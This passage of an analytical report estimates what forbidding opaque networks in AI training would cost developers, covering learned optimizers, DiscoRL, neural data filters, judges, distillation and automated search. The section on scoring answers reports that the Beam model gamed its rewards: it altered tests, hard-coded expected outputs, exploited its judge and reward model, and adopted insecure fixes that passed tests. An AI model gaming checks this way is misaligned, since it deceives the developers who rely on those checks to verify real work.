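A later learned optimizer doesn't change this conclusion. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, from October 2026, describes a network with 37,389 parameters that works on groups of up to 256 parameters and sets how much weight to give gradients from different periods of the run. Meta-training took only 0.87 GPU-hours. On a very small language model, the network reached a loss of 4.250, against 4.268 for Adam, but each step took 2.3 times as long. Adam ran with default settings, and the paper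 has no comparison with Muon. The gain on a second small model was larger, 3.463 against 3.810, but Adam again ran with default settings.

Huang and colleagues write that hand-designed optimizers remain the dominant choice. Moudgil and colleagues used the Kimi variant of Muon as a baseline. It is named after the language models of the Chinese company Moonshot, so at least one developer of large models has worked on adapting Muon to them. The leading American companies publish little about how they train their models, so one of them could be using a learned optimizer without outsiders knowing.

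### DiscoRL

A learned optimizer turns gradients into parameter changes. In reinforcement learning, a network can also supply the targets used to compute the gradients. The best-known example is DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025). Its most broadly trained version is the rule Disco103.

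A hand-written rule calculates each target with a formula, so anyone who knows the inputs can work it out. DQN, a rule from 2015, trains an agent to estimate the future reward from each action. Suppose the agent acts, receives a reward of 1, and estimates the value of the next situation at 10. With future rewards discounted by 1%, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. If the agent had predicted 10, DQN adjusts it to predict slightly more.

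DiscoRL uses a network instead of such a formula. The network takes the agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and returns target probabilities for the agent's actions. If the agent moves left with probability 0.5, the network might return 0.6, and an ordinary optimizer would then adjust the agent's parameters to bring its probability closer to 0.6. The agent also makes extra predictions whose meaning nobody specifies in advance. The network supplies targets for these too, so the discovery process can find which predictions are useful.

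Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, aptly calls the network a teacher. Its weights start out random, so its targets are useless at first. Oh and colleagues let a large population of agents learn from it, each in its own environment. They measured how well the agents performed, traced that performance back through the agents' updates to the network's weights, and adjusted those weights. After this training, they froze the network and used it to train new agents from scratch.

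The discovery process took a lot of computation. Disco57, a version that Oh and colleagues discovered on 57 Atari games, reached its best form after about 600 million steps in each game, or 34 billion in all. Disco103 added two further collections of games and used 2,048 cores of Google's TPU chips for 60 hours. DeepMind has released its weights, so other developers can use the rule without repeating the discovery process.

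*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) gives Disco57's Atari score as 13.86, higher than that of any earlier hand-designed rule. The score is an interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. On the usual scale for Atari, random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. However, Disco57 was discovered on these same games, so the score shows how well a network can do when its designers know the tasks in advance and is weaker evidence of how well it would do on new ones.

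To test transfer, Oh and colleagues used Disco57 to train agents in ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks, neither of which was used to discover it. They then tested both versions on three more games that were not used in discovery: Crafter, a survival game; NetHack, a dungeon game; and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Across the challenging benchmarks they tried, DiscoRL beat the state of the art or was competitive with it. It also worked for agents with many more parameters than those used in its discovery, and it improved as they added more varied environments. This is much better evidence of generalization than there is for learned optimizers on large language models.

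Other researchers have found limits. Gaspard trained small agents for 4 million steps on six standard tasks, with five agents for each rule. Four of the tasks were Atari games, but the agents received the contents of the game's memory instead of images. The table gives the average scores, and higher is better in every row:

| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 |
| Lunar Lander | 94 | 188 |
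| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

The older hand-written rule won four of the six. Disco103's lead on Seaquest was smaller than the variation between agents trained with the same rule. Oh and colleagues designed DiscoRL for very different conditions, with larger agents, images and up to 200 million steps of training, so these results don't contradict the Atari score. They suggest, however, that a developer with a small agent and a short training run has little reason to use Disco103.

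Gaspard also tried to discover a new rule with only 616 GPU-hours of compute, using randomly generated games. Agents trained with the resulting rule did better on every task than agents trained with an untrained network, but they fell short of DQN on all six tasks in the table. More compute might close the gap, since the attempt used less than 1% as many steps as the discovery of Disco57.

Training length also matters in cooperative tasks. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a hand-written rule for teams of agents. In a simulated navigation task, MAPPO was ahead after about 131,000 steps, but Disco103 had overtaken it by about a million. In a cooking game based on *Overcooked*, MAPPO's agents scored 18.5 with their usual partners but 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, while Disco103's agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners.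 The two systems also differ in their networks and how they store experience, so Luo and Li ran additional controls before attributing the results to the learning rules.

### What forbidding these networks would cost

A ban on learned optimizers would add almost no compute to language-model pretraining today, because developers would use Muon instead. Muon matched Celo2 to within chance at 124 million parameters and outperformed ELO-Celo2 at 1.3 billion. On this evidence, the compute multiplier is about 1.

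That estimate could change. The largest of these tests used models far smaller than those the leading companies train. Moudgil and colleagues deliberately kept meta-training small, and suggest that meta-training on language tasks could improve the result. VeLO's failure shows that a huge budget isn't enough, but a company could combine a budget of that size with Celo2's more stable design. A legibility rule would forbid the resulting optimizer even if it worked, so it's harder to estimate the most developers could lose under the rule in the future than what they would lose now.

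Forbidding DiscoRL would hurt developers who train agents to play games, particularly from images and over long runs, because they would have to return to hand-written rules with lower Atari scores. The difference in scores can't be converted into a compute multiplier without knowing how much more training a hand-written rule needs to reach 13.86, if it can reach it at all. For short runs with small agents, Gaspard's results suggest that developers would often lose nothing. The loss for long runs may grow, since adding environments has so far made the discovered rule stronger.

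None of these experiments used DiscoRL to train a language model, so a company that uses reinforcement learning to improve a chatbot would lose no demonstrated benefit by avoiding it. But the narrow rule also forbids reward models, which the same company may depend on.

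## Networks that filter data, score answers and teach other models

Learned optimizers are rare in language-model training, but other networks often run during training. Developers use them to choose documents, score a model's answers, and supply text or targets for a model to imitate. The narrow rule would forbid all of these networks, so how much it would hinder developers depends on how well simpler classifiers, hand-written programs and people can do the same jobs.

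### Choosing documents with a classifier

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to filter web text with a classifier. The developer starts with a small collection of trusted quality and the web crawl itself. Software turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Nait Saada and colleagues use sBert, a neural network that returns 384 numbers per document.

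The developer then trains a classifier to tell trusted documents from an equal number of crawled ones. A logistic regression is enough. It multiplies each of the 384 numbers by a weight, adds the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. Finally, the developer scores the crawl and keeps the highest-scoring fraction. If 90% of a sample scores below 0.7, a developer who wants to keep 10% sets the cutoff at 0.7.

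The score doesn't measure only how much a document resembles the trusted collection. An ideal classifier would give document $x$ the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{HQ}}(x)}{p_{\text{HQ}}(x) + p_{\text{LQ}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{HQ}}$ is the probability of the document in the trusted, high-quality collection and $p_{\text{LQ}}$ its probability in the crawl. Suppose one kind of document has a probability of 0.02 in both. It scores 0.5. Another kind has a probability of 0.01 in the trusted collection and 0.002 in the crawl, and scores 0.83. The second kind ranks higher although it is rarer in the trusted collection, because it is rarer still in the crawl.

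The regression is linear, but its inputs come from a neural network, so the classifier as a whole is a running network. Many developers use fastText instead, a text classifier from 2016 that needs no neural network. FastText learns a short list of numbers for every word and, if the developer wishes, for every pair of neighbouring words. It averages these lists over the document and computes a weighted sum of the result. Both steps are linear, so a reader can merge them into a single weight $a_i$ for each word or pair:

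$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar a}}, \qquad \bar a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i.$$

If three words have weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, the average is 0.5, which gives a score of 0.62. The merged weights form a long table in which anyone can look up a word's weight, so the narrow rule allows fastText as a searched artifact.

In a neural classifier, the effect of a word depends on the words around it, so there is no such table. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) pass each document through XLM-RoBERTa, a network trained on about 100 languages. They feed the 768 numbers it returns into a second network with 256 hidden units. The second network alone has about 197,000 weights.

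Turki and colleagues used classifiers of this kind to select text for language models with a billion parameters, each trained on 103 billion tokens. For Chinese, average benchmark accuracy rose from 40.2% without a classifier to 41.9% with one trained on Chinese and 42.4% with one trained on many languages. For Spanish, the corresponding figures were 36.4%, 37.5% and 38.6%. A classifier trained only on Nordic languages selected French text slightly better than one trained on French.

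That last result is impressive, but nobody can fully explain it. Turki and colleagues cannot tell whether their classifier responds to something like quality or to formatting that the trusted collections share across languages, such as Wikipedia's markup. Someone reading the code could see how the developer built the classifier, but not which features of a text it selects for.

FastText is also much faster. In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) needed 30 minutes to classify 100 billion tokens with fastText and 1,290 minutes with BERT, a neural network with 110 million parameters. Some developers would therefore choose the readable option even without a rule.

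### What a better classifier is worth

DCLM, a 2024 project, helped make fastText the standard classifier for filtering training data. Its researchers built training sets by filtering Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with hand-written rules and then with a fastText classifier. They trained the classifier to recognize text that resembled explanations from a Reddit forum and answers to instructions. Nait Saada and colleagues cite DCLM for the finding that classifiers are the most effective filters in practice.

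Gowtham and colleagues, who work for a company that prepares such data, measured the effect of each kind of filter by training models with 530 million parameters on the output of each stage of their pipeline. The average benchmark score was 41.23 after they extracted the text from web pages, 45.45 after they applied hand-written filters and removed duplicates, and 48.22 after they applied the fastText classifier. The classifier accounted for about 40% of the total gain.

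These scores probably overstate how well the classifier works. Gowtham and colleagues used two fastText models and kept a document if either scored it highly enough. They trained one of the two to find documents that resemble practice questions from the same nine benchmarks they used for evaluation. Models trained on that selection should do well on those benchmarks, but may gain less on other tasks.

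The narrow rule would allow everything in this pipeline that scores a document. A neural network helped label the 200,000 documents used to train the second fastText model, but it only helped find that model's table of weights.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the clearest recent evidence that a better classifier saves compute. Beam is an open-weight language model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. It has 501 billion of them and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. To test a change to the data, Reflection AI first trained a series of baseline models of increasing size and fitted a curve to their losses, $L = aC^b + c$, where $C$ is the training compute and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. If the changed data produces loss $L$ with compute $C$, its compute efficiency is

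$$\text{CE} = \frac{1}{C}\left(\frac{L-c}{a}\right)^{1/b}.$$

Raising to the power of $1/b$ gives the compute that the baseline would need to reach the same loss. A compute multiplier of 1.35 therefore means that a developer without the improvement would need 35% more compute.

Reflection AI trained its classifier on labels from a language model. A strong model with a hand-written prompt judged several hundred thousand documents, and Reflection AI then trained a small classifier to reproduce the judgments. It also trained fastText on the same labels and compared both with two widely used public classifiers, DCLM's fastText and FineWeb-Edu, which looks for educational text:

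| Test | DCLM fastText | FineWeb-Edu | Reflection AI's fastText | Reflection AI's in-house classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web documents (AUC) | 0.595 | 0.664 | 0.850 | 0.949 |
| Deliberately difficult documents (AUC) | 0.648 | 0.517 | 0.746 | 0.913 |
| Agreement with a reference ranking | 0.017 | 0.371 | 0.687 | 0.878 |

The AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen good document above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The reference ranking in the last row came from another language model. Much of the improvement came from better labels, which raised fastText's AUC on ordinary documents from 0.595 to 0.850 with no change in the type of model.

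Reflection AI then used the classifiers to decide how often each part of its English web text should appear in training. Its in-house classifier achieved a compute efficiency of 1.35 relative to DCLM's fastText. The report describes it as a "small classifier" and doesn't disclose its architecture. It's probably a neural network, since Reflection AI lists it separately from fastText and it did much better with the same labels. If so, the narrow rule would forbid it.

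Forbidding the in-house classifier would reduce compute efficiency by a factor of less than 1.35, however, because Reflection AI could switch to its own fastText instead of DCLM's. It reports that the classifiers ranked in the same order when it trained models on the data they selected, but its text gives no separate figure for its own fastText. On the three tests in the table, that fastText closed 72%, 37% and 78% of the gap between DCLM's classifier and the in-house one. If compute efficiency rose in the same proportions, losing the in-house classifier would reduce it by a factor of between about 1.06 and 1.20. This is a rough estimate, and differences below 5% are within the noise of Reflection AI's method.

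The estimate also covers only part of the training data. Reflection AI varied only the English web text, which makes up 35% of Beam's training tokens, and measured the gain on general web text. It expected no gain on code or science and used them as controls.

FastText did worst on the difficult documents, which include well-written pages on taboo subjects. A table of word weights is likely to struggle there because the words alone are a poor guide to the quality of the writing. A developer who wanted a readable filter would therefore lose the most accuracy on documents with misleading vocabulary.

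Simple rules do well on narrower problems. Reflection AI converted PDF pages to text with a neural network that sometimes repeated itself endlessly. It detected these failures with a logistic regression that had nine main inputs, such as how far the text can be compressed and how many lines in a row are identical. The regression caught 99.3% of severe cases and wrongly flagged 0.06% of clean pages. Measures of contrast and printed shapes were enough to find 96.5% of blank pages.

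Reflection AI found that a standard set of hand-written filters would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in its technical web collections, presumably because code and equations fail rules designed for prose. It therefore wrote separate rules for each subject. Software tried many simple conditions and measured how much each one improved the average quality of the remaining text. People then inspected what the best candidates would delete before choosing one. These rules cut the non-duplicate web text from 52.7 trillion tokens to 19.5 trillion. Quality classifiers then halved the remaining text, but Reflection AI did not use them on the mathematical pages.

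### Filtering when compute is plentiful

A ban on neural filters would cost nothing if models did better without filters. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested that possibility. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions:

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" and "of" | 50.4% |
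| Limited repetition | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb, which combines these with similar rules | 13% |
| Full DCLM pipeline, which adds deduplication and fastText | 2.1% |

They trained models on each version for different lengths of time and compared the best results, regardless of how much compute each took. Models in the study had between 15 million and 7 billion parameters. The main measure was the average loss on three collections of cleaner text, two of them educational or synthetic.

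The smallest model did better with most of the filters, and longer training showed no sign of changing that. But models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered text.

Mohri and colleagues found that large models gained even from deliberately damaged text. They added web documents with shuffled words to the training data, in amounts up to eight times the original sample. After about 11 billion tokens of training, a 330-million-parameter model did better with most of these additions than without them. Shuffling "The capital of France is Paris" destroys the sentence, but "France" and "Paris" still appear together, so the model can learn that they are related.

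Unfiltered text has an advantage only when good text runs out. DCLM's filters left only about 14 million tokens of the sample, so a long run repeated them hundreds of times. A developer with a larger crawl can train for longer before repeating anything. Mohri and colleagues therefore varied the size of the sample, comparing the unfiltered text only with RefinedWeb. With a billion-parameter model, the unfiltered text did better after about one pass through 670 million tokens, about three passes through 2 billion, and about ten through 10 billion.

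They extrapolated from these results to DCLM's whole pool of 240 trillion tokens, first assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and then assuming four passes through the data. In both projections, unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. Training compute is roughly $6NM$, where $N$ is the number of training tokens and $M$ the number of parameters. Four passes through the pool are 960 trillion tokens, so the second projection implies a model with about 170 trillion parameters.

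Mohri and colleagues put the largest current training runs at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, so the projected run would need 2,000 times as much compute. They cite a forecast of $10^{29}$ operations by 2030. Developers are still well short of the compute at which they could drop filtering, and Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to stay important when compute is scarce.

The projection is also weak evidence about neural classifiers, because RefinedWeb doesn't include a quality classifier. The projection also extends results from samples of up to 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times larger. Its models were all dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token, whereas Beam uses only 23.4 billion of its parameters for each token. But Reflection AI's experiments point in a similar direction. The company divided its English text into twenty quality levels, and the best number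 to keep rose from three for the smallest models to six for the largest tested. It kept nine levels for Beam.

Loss may also be the wrong measure of what a filter does. Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on increasingly strict selections from the web. With most trusted collections, stricter filtering raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But as filtering got stricter, the loss on the trusted text fell at first and then rose, except when ARC-Easy itself was the trusted collection. With two of the collections, models trained with the strictest filters predicted the trusted text worse than a model trained without filtering.

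Nait Saada and colleagues attribute this to the ratio in the classifier's score, which favours documents that resemble the part of the trusted collection least like the web. They divided one trusted collection into ten groups by score and found that stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the highest-scoring groups and sharply raised it on the lowest. The highest-scoring groups happened to resemble the benchmark more closely.

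A developer might honestly describe such a filter as selecting text similar to a trusted collection and be partly wrong. An auditor could look up the words responsible for a high fastText score, but would have to use experiments like these to infer which text a neural classifier scores highly.

### Scoring answers with programs and networks

Reflection AI trained Beam on programming problems by running each solution against a set of tests and giving a reward of 1 only if it passed them all. A person can read the tests and predict the reward for any solution. Such programmatic checks work wherever someone can write down what counts as correct.

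Where no program will do, developers use a reward model or a judge. A traditional reward model learns from pairs of answers that people have compared. It gives each answer a number $r$, and training adjusts its parameters so that the numbers predict people's choices. Under the standard Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

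A score lead of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. The other kind of scorer, a judge, is also a running network. It is a general language model that receives written instructions, often a list of criteria called a rubric, and returns a verdict. People can read the rubric but can't predict from it how the network will judge a new answer.

Reflection AI used judges even for tasks that a program checked. In one exercise, the model had to answer a request while obeying a constraint, such as a length limit or a list of forbidden words, and a short program checked the constraint. When the program alone set the reward, the model obeyed the constraint without properly doing what the user had asked. Reflection AI then required a judge to confirm that the answer addressed the request.

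Tests of software have a similar weakness. A model can pass them by altering the tests or writing the expected outputs into its code. After a solution passed, a judge looked for such tricks, and a flagged solution received no more reward than a failed one. Reflection AI revised the judge's rubric during training as the model found new tricks. The problem persisted in a later test by the security company Gray Swan, where Beam adopted, in 6 of 44 attempts, an insecure fix that passed the tests.

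No test could determine whether professional work, such as reports, spreadsheets and presentations, was useful, so a judge network with access to tools opened the files, checked the calculations and scored each item on a rubric. Answers that scored above a fixed threshold received a reward of 1, and all others received 0. The threshold and the rubric are readable, but the reward depends on how the network scores each item.

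Judges can also fail badly. In Reflection AI's first attempt to train for helpful conversation, the model improved early and then collapsed as it found ways to exploit its reward model. In a second attempt, progress stopped early. Scores rose throughout training only after Reflection AI switched to stronger judges and better reference answers and fixed the known exploits. The reward model also favoured long answers, so Reflection AI subtracted a penalty for length.

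A simpler reward also helped Reflection AI discourage guessing. It had first tried five levels of reward that depended on how confident an answer sounded, but the model learned to word its answers to exploit the judge. The new reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right with probability $p$ scores $p$ on average by answering, so answering is better than declining only when $p$ is above 0.5. This reasoning is easy to follow, but a judge still had to decide whether each answer matched the correct one.

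Programs can sometimes replace judges. Reflection AI found that judges became less reliable as documents grew longer. For some long-document tasks, it therefore started from database tables, used a database program to compute the correct answer, and presented the underlying facts as documents mixed with irrelevant ones. A written rule determined the reward. This method works for questions about counting, ranking and finding facts, but not for judging whether an explanation is clear.

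The readable substitute is good for programming and mathematics, but a developer who relied on it alone would need another way to catch cheating. Better tests would help, and Reflection AI removed many tasks that its model had learned to cheat on. Reflection AI reports no training run without the judge, so this work doesn't show how much the judge contributed.

No program scores conversation nearly as well as a neural network. People could score the answers, but not nearly fast enough. Reflection AI collected human ratings on 200–300 prompts every two weeks, while its training after the initial stages produced more than 100 million attempts at tasks. At one minute each, rating even 1% of those would take over 16,000 hours. Reflection AI used the human ratings to calibrate its judges, which predicted that people would prefer Beam to the rival model GLM-5.2 in 56.5% of comparisons. Human raters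 preferred Beam in 56.3%.

Forbidding networks that score answers would force a developer to use more compute, and its models would still lack some abilities. If no readable program can tell a good answer from a bad one, more compute can't make up for the missing reward.

### Learning from a teacher model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the simplest version the teacher writes answers and the student trains on them as it would on any other text. In on-policy distillation the student writes the answers. At each position, the developer compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token $v$ and trains the student to reduce the difference:

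$$D = \sum_v p_{\text{student}}(v)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{student}}(v)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(v)}.$$

If the student gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the teacher gives both 0.5, then $D$ is about 0.19. $D$ is zero when the student and teacher give the same probabilities. The teacher has much the same role as DiscoRL's network, which also supplies target probabilities.

Reflection AI used this method to combine two versions of Beam. It had trained one for programming, mathematics and work with software tools and the other for conversation, safety and following instructions. The student learned from the first on technical tasks and from the second in conversation. For some tasks, such as following instructions, software chose between the teachers at random. The student received no other reward at this stage.

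| Benchmark | Technical teacher | Conversation teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 0.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 |

The student matched or beat the better teacher on most tests and fell about three points short on DeepSWE. Reflection AI also tried training the student only on written examples, including some from both teachers, but this did not recover both teachers' performance. On-policy distillation therefore helped, but the report gives no figure for the difference.

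Under the narrow rule, both teachers are running networks, even though they and the student began as copies of the same model. The obvious alternative is to train a single model on all the tasks with reinforcement learning. Reflection AI doesn't report a comparison between the two methods, so the compute multiplier for this kind of distillation is unknown.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives better evidence that developers can do without an outside teacher model. It describes a model trained without distillation from other companies' models. Microsoft AI first trained the model on 30 trillion tokens of human-written text and tried to remove AI-generated pages from the data it collected. The model then learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without examples of reasoning from another model. It scored 94.5% on AIME 2026 and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro.

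Microsoft AI defends this choice on practical grounds, arguing that a model acquires abilities faster through imitation, but that those abilities lack the "steerability and robustness" needed for long reinforcement learning. Beam scored higher on the same two benchmarks, at 96.9% and 67.1%. But Beam appeared five months later, and the two models differ in size, data and method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of distillation.

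MAI-Thinking-1 would not clearly satisfy the narrow rule either. Microsoft AI trained three specialist models and combined them into one. Its reinforcement learning included self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own output or that of an earlier copy, and the rule's exemption for the model being trained doesn't cover a saved copy. Microsoft AI's results show that human text can replace an outside teacher in the first and longest stage of training, but not whether a developer could avoid teachers in the later stages.

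Developers also use networks to write or rewrite training text. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025), at Nvidia, combined several quality classifiers with rephrased web text and looser hand-written filters. After training on a trillion tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model that used their data scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, than one that used DCLM's data. Because they changed all three at once, the result doesn't isolate the effect of rephrasing.

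Reflection AI relied on such text more heavily in Beam's later training. Models turned forum threads into new questions and answers, wrote university mathematics problems from a list of several thousand concepts, and explained changes to software. A separate open-weight model answered questions about long documents, and Reflection AI says these answers significantly improved results on long-document benchmarks. People could write similar material, and Reflection AI bought some of its tasks from outside suppliers. It describes those tasks as high in quality but expensive, which is partly why it built its own generators. Text written by people, the readable substitute for this kind of teacher, may be just as good per page, but the developer could afford far fewer pages.

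A strict reading of the narrow rule would also forbid the network that Reflection AI used to transcribe PDF pages, since it wrote text that went into training. PDFs make up a large part of Beam's data, so this could be one of the rule's more disruptive effects. Unlike with other machine-written text, however, a person can check any transcribed page against the original.

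## Searches that leave a readable result

The narrow rule allows the results of automated search, such as formulas, layer plans, data proportions and short programs, while the broad rule forbids any that nobody can give reasons for. Moving from the narrow rule to the broad one therefore sacrifices only the advantage that the forbidden results have over what people could have designed or tuned by hand. Published gains are often large, but many shrink when researchers tune the alternative with equal care.

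### Lion, an update rule found by evolving programs

Lion, from 2023, stores a single running average of the gradient, the momentum $m$. At each step it mixes the momentum with the new gradient $g$, keeps only the sign of the result, and moves the parameter by a fixed amount, apart from the pull towards zero:

$$c_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,g_t,$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\big(\operatorname{sign}(c_t) + \lambda\,\theta_{t-1}\big),$$

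$$m_t = 0.99\,m_{t-1} + 0.01\,g_t.$$

Suppose a parameter is 0.5, its momentum is 0.01 and the new gradient is −0.2, with $\eta = 0.0001$ and $\lambda = 1$. The mixture is 0.009 − 0.02 = −0.011, so its sign is −1. The sign term raises the parameter by 0.0001 and the pull towards zero lowers it by 0.00005, so it ends at 0.50005. The momentum falls to 0.0079 but stays positive. Lion's update therefore follows the sudden change in the gradient, while the momentum still reflects the older trend. A gradient of −2,000 would have moved the parameter by the same amount at this step.

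Chen and colleagues started their search with 1,000 programs, all based on AdamW. In each cycle, software picked two programs at random, copied the better one, and inserted, deleted or altered one statement in the copy. The edited copy then replaced the oldest program. Statements could use any of 45 mathematical functions. Testing a program took less than 20 minutes on one TPU chip, and the whole search took about 3,000 chip-days.

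Chen and colleagues' evolutionary search beat both random programs and a search that changed only AdamW's constants, even though both alternatives had four times as much compute. In another test, they tried more than two million random programs, and the best was clearly worse than AdamW.

Success on small tasks didn't reliably predict success on large ones, however. As the search went on, programs kept improving on the small tasks but at some point began to do worse on a task about 500 times larger. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the promising programs on larger and larger tasks, then simplified the winner by hand. In doing so, they rounded the decay rate of its slow running average from 0.997 to Lion's 0.99, which shortened the average from roughly 330 steps to 100, so the exact values from the search evidently weren't essential.

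Chen and colleagues reported that Lion used up to 50% less compute than AdamW on two small text collections. On a much larger collection, they trained models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters and found no difference in how well the models predicted text between Lion and Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam. Lion's models scored slightly better on benchmarks, but they consider prediction arguably the more reliable measure. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) describes other researchers' test on a model with 355 million parameters, in which AdamW slightly outperformed Lion. It also suggests that such results may disagree because inventors know their own optimizer best and tune it more successfully than its rivals.

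The fairest comparison comes from Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They tuned eleven optimizers separately, then estimated how much data AdamW would need to match the loss each of the others reached. Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly faster, but it fell further behind as models grew. Lion worked best with a weight decay (the $\lambda$ in the formula) of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1, so using the same value for both would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

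A developer who gave up Lion would therefore need almost no extra compute, and might need less. The main drawback would be higher memory use, because AdamW stores two running averages per parameter and Lion stores only one. Chen and colleagues could train one image model on 8 chips with Lion but needed at least 16 with AdamW. Lion's training steps were also usually 2–15% faster.

A later search, described in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), produced a rule that also uses the sign of the update but combines it with terms like Adam's. The two searches arrived at the sign independently, which is some evidence that it is useful. The later rule's running averages keep 0.855 and 0.936 of their old values at each step, so they have a shorter memory than Adam's. This may only be because the test runs lasted just 500 steps.

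### Architectures and hyperparameters

Software that searches for settings proposes a combination, such as 12 layers and a learning rate of 0.03, trains a small model with it, and uses the results so far to choose the next combination. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) describes the classical version, in which people first define a fixed set of options and the software searches only within it. Afterwards the developer has a short list of values and can discard the trial models.

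Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, compared nine ways of running this loop. They used nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy, with about 50 million parameters. The search covered 14 settings, including the number of layers, the model's width, the batch size and four learning rates. Each trial lasted five minutes on one GPU. Every method had 24 hours, and Ferreira and colleagues ran each of them three times. They measured the result in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better:

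| Method | How it chooses settings | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting settings | By hand | About 0.991 |
| Random search | At random | 0.9873 |
| CMA-ES | Draws from a cloud of settings that moves towards good results | 0.9785 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent | Edits the training code directly | 0.9770 |
| TPE | Estimates which settings tend to give good results | 0.9768 |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | CMA-ES, with a language model consulted on 30% of trials | 0.9739 |

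TPE lowered the starting figure by 1.4%, and random search lowered it by about a quarter as much. Random search lost 56% of its trials to out-of-memory errors, while TPE lost only 11%. Part of TPE's advantage therefore came from learning which models would fit on the GPU, which an engineer could also work out.

Karpathy's settings were only a starting point, so the 1.4% may exceed what a search would add to careful hand tuning. In an example of careful tuning, Wen and colleagues changed one setting at a time, kept any new value that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until nothing helped. In one case, a longer warm-up (the early phase in which the learning rate rises) and a smaller batch lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263.

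Tuning the learning rate can speed up training more than switching to a new optimizer. When Wen and colleagues took a widely used recipe based on GPT-3 and tuned only its learning rate, a model with 100 million parameters trained up to twice as fast. No optimizer in their study was more than 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW. A legibility rule that stopped developers from tuning the learning rate would make training much slower, but they can find a good value without an opaque search, by training a few models with different learning rates and plotting the losses.

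Developers can't afford many such trials with large models, so Wen and colleagues fitted a formula for each important setting $h$:

$$h(N,D) = \alpha N^{-A} D^{-B} + \beta.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the amount of training data, and the other four symbols are constants fitted to 12 smaller experiments. To check the formulas, they ran a full round of AdamW tuning on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. The settings from the formulas gave a loss within 0.003 of the best they found. Anyone can calculate a setting from such a formula, even without a theory that explains the constants.

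Neither study compares an automated search with one-at-a-time tuning on the same model, so the extra gain from searching all the settings together is uncertain. It is probably much smaller than the gain from tuning them at all.

### Data proportions

A developer also has to decide how much of the training text should come from each source. If source $k$ has share $w_k$, the shares add up to 1 and the model sees text drawn from

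$$p_w(x) = \sum_k w_k\, p(x \mid D_k),$$

where $p(x \mid D_k)$ is the distribution of text within that source. Trying many mixtures on a full-sized model would be far too expensive, so developers usually test them on small models, called proxies.

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early method. It compares a small proxy model with a reference model during training. If the proxy predicts a source worse than the reference model does, the difference is that source's excess loss. The software multiplies each source's share by $e^{\text{step} \times \text{excess loss}}$ and rescales the shares to add up to 1. For example, with a step of 1, two sources with equal shares and excess losses of 0.3 and 0.1 would move to shares of about 0.55 and 0.45. This gives more weight to the sources the proxy still has most to learn about. The final list is the average of the shares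 over the whole run.

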